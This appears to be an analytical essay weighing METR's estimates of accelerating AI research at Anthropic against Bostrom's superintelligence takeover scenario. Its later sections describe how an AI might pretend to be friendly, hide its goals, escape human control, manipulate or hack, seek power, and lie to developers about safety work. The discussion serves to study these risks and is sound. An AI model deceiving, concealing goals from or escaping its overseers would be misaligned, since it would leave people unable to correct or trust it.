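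Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the supporting figures.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
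| The same, under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is evidence against the worry that a few slow tasks already hold back the rest, though such a bottleneck might appear later, when AI does a larger share of the work.

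This is good support for the step from capable AI to better AI, and moderate support for fast growth. Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The growth is still well short of an explosion, and people and AI produced it together.

The finding is much less informative about how research skill turns into other skills. The capability index combines many test results into one number, so it can rise quickly while some abilities hardly improve, and AI would probably improve most on well-specified tasks. In another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

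Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, improvements in programming are not producing equally fast improvements in everything else. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and it is reasonable to hold both views if $\beta$ is small for most open-ended skills.

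The gap between testable and open-ended skills may still close. More capable models may learn to judge open-ended work, and an automated researcher could look for better ways to train skills that lack a clear test. AI's rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index, whose freelance projects are less tidy than olympiad problems, also suggest that open-ended skills are improving, even if the gap is growing today.

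For now, AI can speed up research without posing a high risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a takeover would need from the start

Bostrom describes how an AI might take control of the world in four phases, which *Superintelligence 8* summarises:

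1. Researchers build a seed AI, which becomes more and more useful for improving itself.
2. The AI takes over most of the work of improving itself, and an intelligence explosion follows. It perhaps develops all the superpowers it lacked.
3. It prepares in secret. It makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes from human control if necessary.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they cannot resist.

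The system needs only the first of Bostrom's superpowers, intelligence amplification, at the start. It can develop the others later, but it needs some of them before it can safely take its next step.

| Superpower | When the scenario needs it | Can a system practise it on a computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | From the start | Largely, though big training runs take time |
| Strategising | Before it begins to hide anything | Poorly, because real cases are few and results are slow |
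| Social manipulation | During secret preparation, if it needs people's help | Partly, using recorded conversations |
| Hacking | During secret preparation, if it has to escape | Largely, on copies of real software |
| Economic productivity | During secret preparation, if it needs money | Partly, but customers and markets decide the result |
| Technology research | Before it acts openly | Designs can be tested in simulation, but many need a laboratory |

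Strategising poses a particular difficulty for the argument. To pretend to be friendly, a system has to understand that people would object to its goals, what they watch for and what they would do if they found out. A system skilled only at research would know none of this. It might reveal its goals, or see no reason to hide them, while its developers could still correct it. The scenario is most plausible if the system learns to strategise early, but strategising is one of the skills with the poorest feedback to learn from.

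The uneven generalist is a better candidate than the researcher. It may already know from its training that developers monitor AI systems and can shut them down. Even as a mediocre strategist, it could conceal something from people who weren't looking closely, though concealment at that level falls far short of a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

A system might not need every superpower, because one could make up for the lack of another. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* imagined an AI that can only trade shares, but does it so well that it ends up with much of the world's wealth. Another participant replied that governments would close the stock markets first. A third pointed out that such an AI could grow by paying people to work for it. A narrow system could then hire people with the skills it lacked.

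Bostrom himself thinks a few narrow strengths could be enough in some circumstances. He defines a threshold above which a patient, well-coordinated actor with no opponents could eventually take over much of the reachable universe. He considers this threshold low because human intelligence would pass it, as would some sets of skills that are strong in only a few areas. But an actor with no opponents has already won the struggle on Earth. So even if such an actor could use its power over a very long time without broad abilities, it doesn't follow that a narrow system could defeat people who were trying to stop it.

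### Whether more intelligence brings more power

Davis doubted that even a broad superintelligence would have such power. Bostrom compares the gap between people and a superintelligence to the gap between people and much simpler animals. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule them. He added that brains grew enormously during the evolution leading to humans without any comparable gain in power.

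MIRI objects that Davis overstates Bostrom's claims. Davis describes Bostrom as believing that an AI would achieve "virtual omnipotence", whereas a decisive advantage need only be like the one people have over chimpanzees. MIRI also argues that a million-fold difference in speed, or the ability to copy a trained mind, has no counterpart among mammals. Evolution could not easily produce such advantages, so their absence from nature is little evidence about machines.

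Davis is right that comparing species cannot tell us how much power a given gain in intelligence brings. MIRI's reply works because it drops that comparison and relies on speed and copying, which engineers can measure. The reply also makes the argument depend less on intelligence being a single thing. But extra speed helps a system only with the skills it has, so the reply is much more convincing for the all-rounder than for the researcher.

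### Goals and the desire for power

The argument's steps about goals depend least on breadth and superhuman performance arriving together. Bostrom's claim that a capable system could have almost any goal is no less plausible if the system is good at some things and bad at others. The claim does assume that the system has a goal. AlphaFold has none in the relevant sense, and Drexler's services would have only limited ones.

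Fodor thinks breadth would count against the orthogonality thesis. A system that could do nearly everything people do could reflect on moral dilemmas, write poetry and question its own desires. He finds it extraordinarily unlikely that such a system would still see no reason to do anything except make paperclips. A narrow planner might never question its goal, but it would also lack most of the superpowers. So he thinks that as a system becomes more general, its abilities become more dangerous but its goals are less likely to be absurd.

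Davis made a similar argument about manipulation. To manipulate people well, an AI has to understand what they consider moral, and he could not see why it would be hard to make such an AI behave morally. MIRI answers that a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. This seems right, since a good fraudster knows what honest people expect. But MIRI's answer doesn't completely address Fodor's claim, which is about what happens when a mind examines its own goals. A reader of Fodor's essay replied that some famous intellectuals have been very learned and still held terrible moral views, and that a machine could have thoughtful goals that are still disastrous for people.

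Instrumental convergence depends more on breadth than on superhuman performance. A system will seek money or computing power only if it can work out how they would help, which a Go program cannot do. A system with broad but uneven abilities may recognize that power is useful long before it is good at getting it. Such a system might make early, unsuccessful attempts to gain power, which would at least serve as a warning.

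If progress is uneven and AI improves first at what people can check, its ability to build more powerful AI may outpace its ability to help make that AI safe. MIRI points out that developers don't have to solve every problem before they build a general AI, because they could leave some to the AI. An AI that cannot see could work on computer vision, and its developers could easily tell whether it was succeeding. Giving a machine good values is harder to delegate, because people disagree about what counts as success and an untrustworthy AI might lie about the answer.

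### Possible, sudden or single

Bostrom's scenario combines three conclusions: that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, that the catastrophe would happen suddenly, and that a single system would be responsible. These conclusions depend on the assumption to different degrees.

The claim that superintelligence would arrive suddenly depends most on the assumption. Fast progress in AI research is not enough, because AI would also have to gain every other skill needed for a takeover quickly. That would happen if skills share a strong common core, or if an automated researcher can build new ones without waiting for people or experiments. If AI lags behind in strategy, persuasion or laboratory work, people will have time to see what is coming and respond, even while AI is extraordinary at other things.

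Whether one system would dominate depends partly on speed. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path six months apart, and capability doubles every $T$ months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

$$2^{6/T}$$

A laboratory six months ahead of its rival would be only 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month, and that lead could be decisive. The argument that a lead could be decisive is also weaker if progress is uneven, because one laboratory may lead in hacking while another leads in technology research. Sotala adds that a world able to build a general AI would already have many sophisticated narrow ones, some of which could help to detect and resist it.

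A catastrophe could happen slowly and without a single winner. Several systems with uneven abilities could together have the necessary skills, or people could supply what a system lacks, as when a government gives a factory to a system that is superb at designing weapons. Companies and armies could also hand over one decision after another to AI systems because their advice was usually good, which is the danger Ngo raised about chief executives. Each of these routes requires only that some systems become very capable, that they or their users have harmful goals, and that nobody stops them in time.

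Slower change would give people more time to find and correct problems, but they would still have to be able to recognise them. In open-ended work such as strategy, the lack of clear feedback slows an AI's progress, but it also makes it hard for people to tell good advice from bad.
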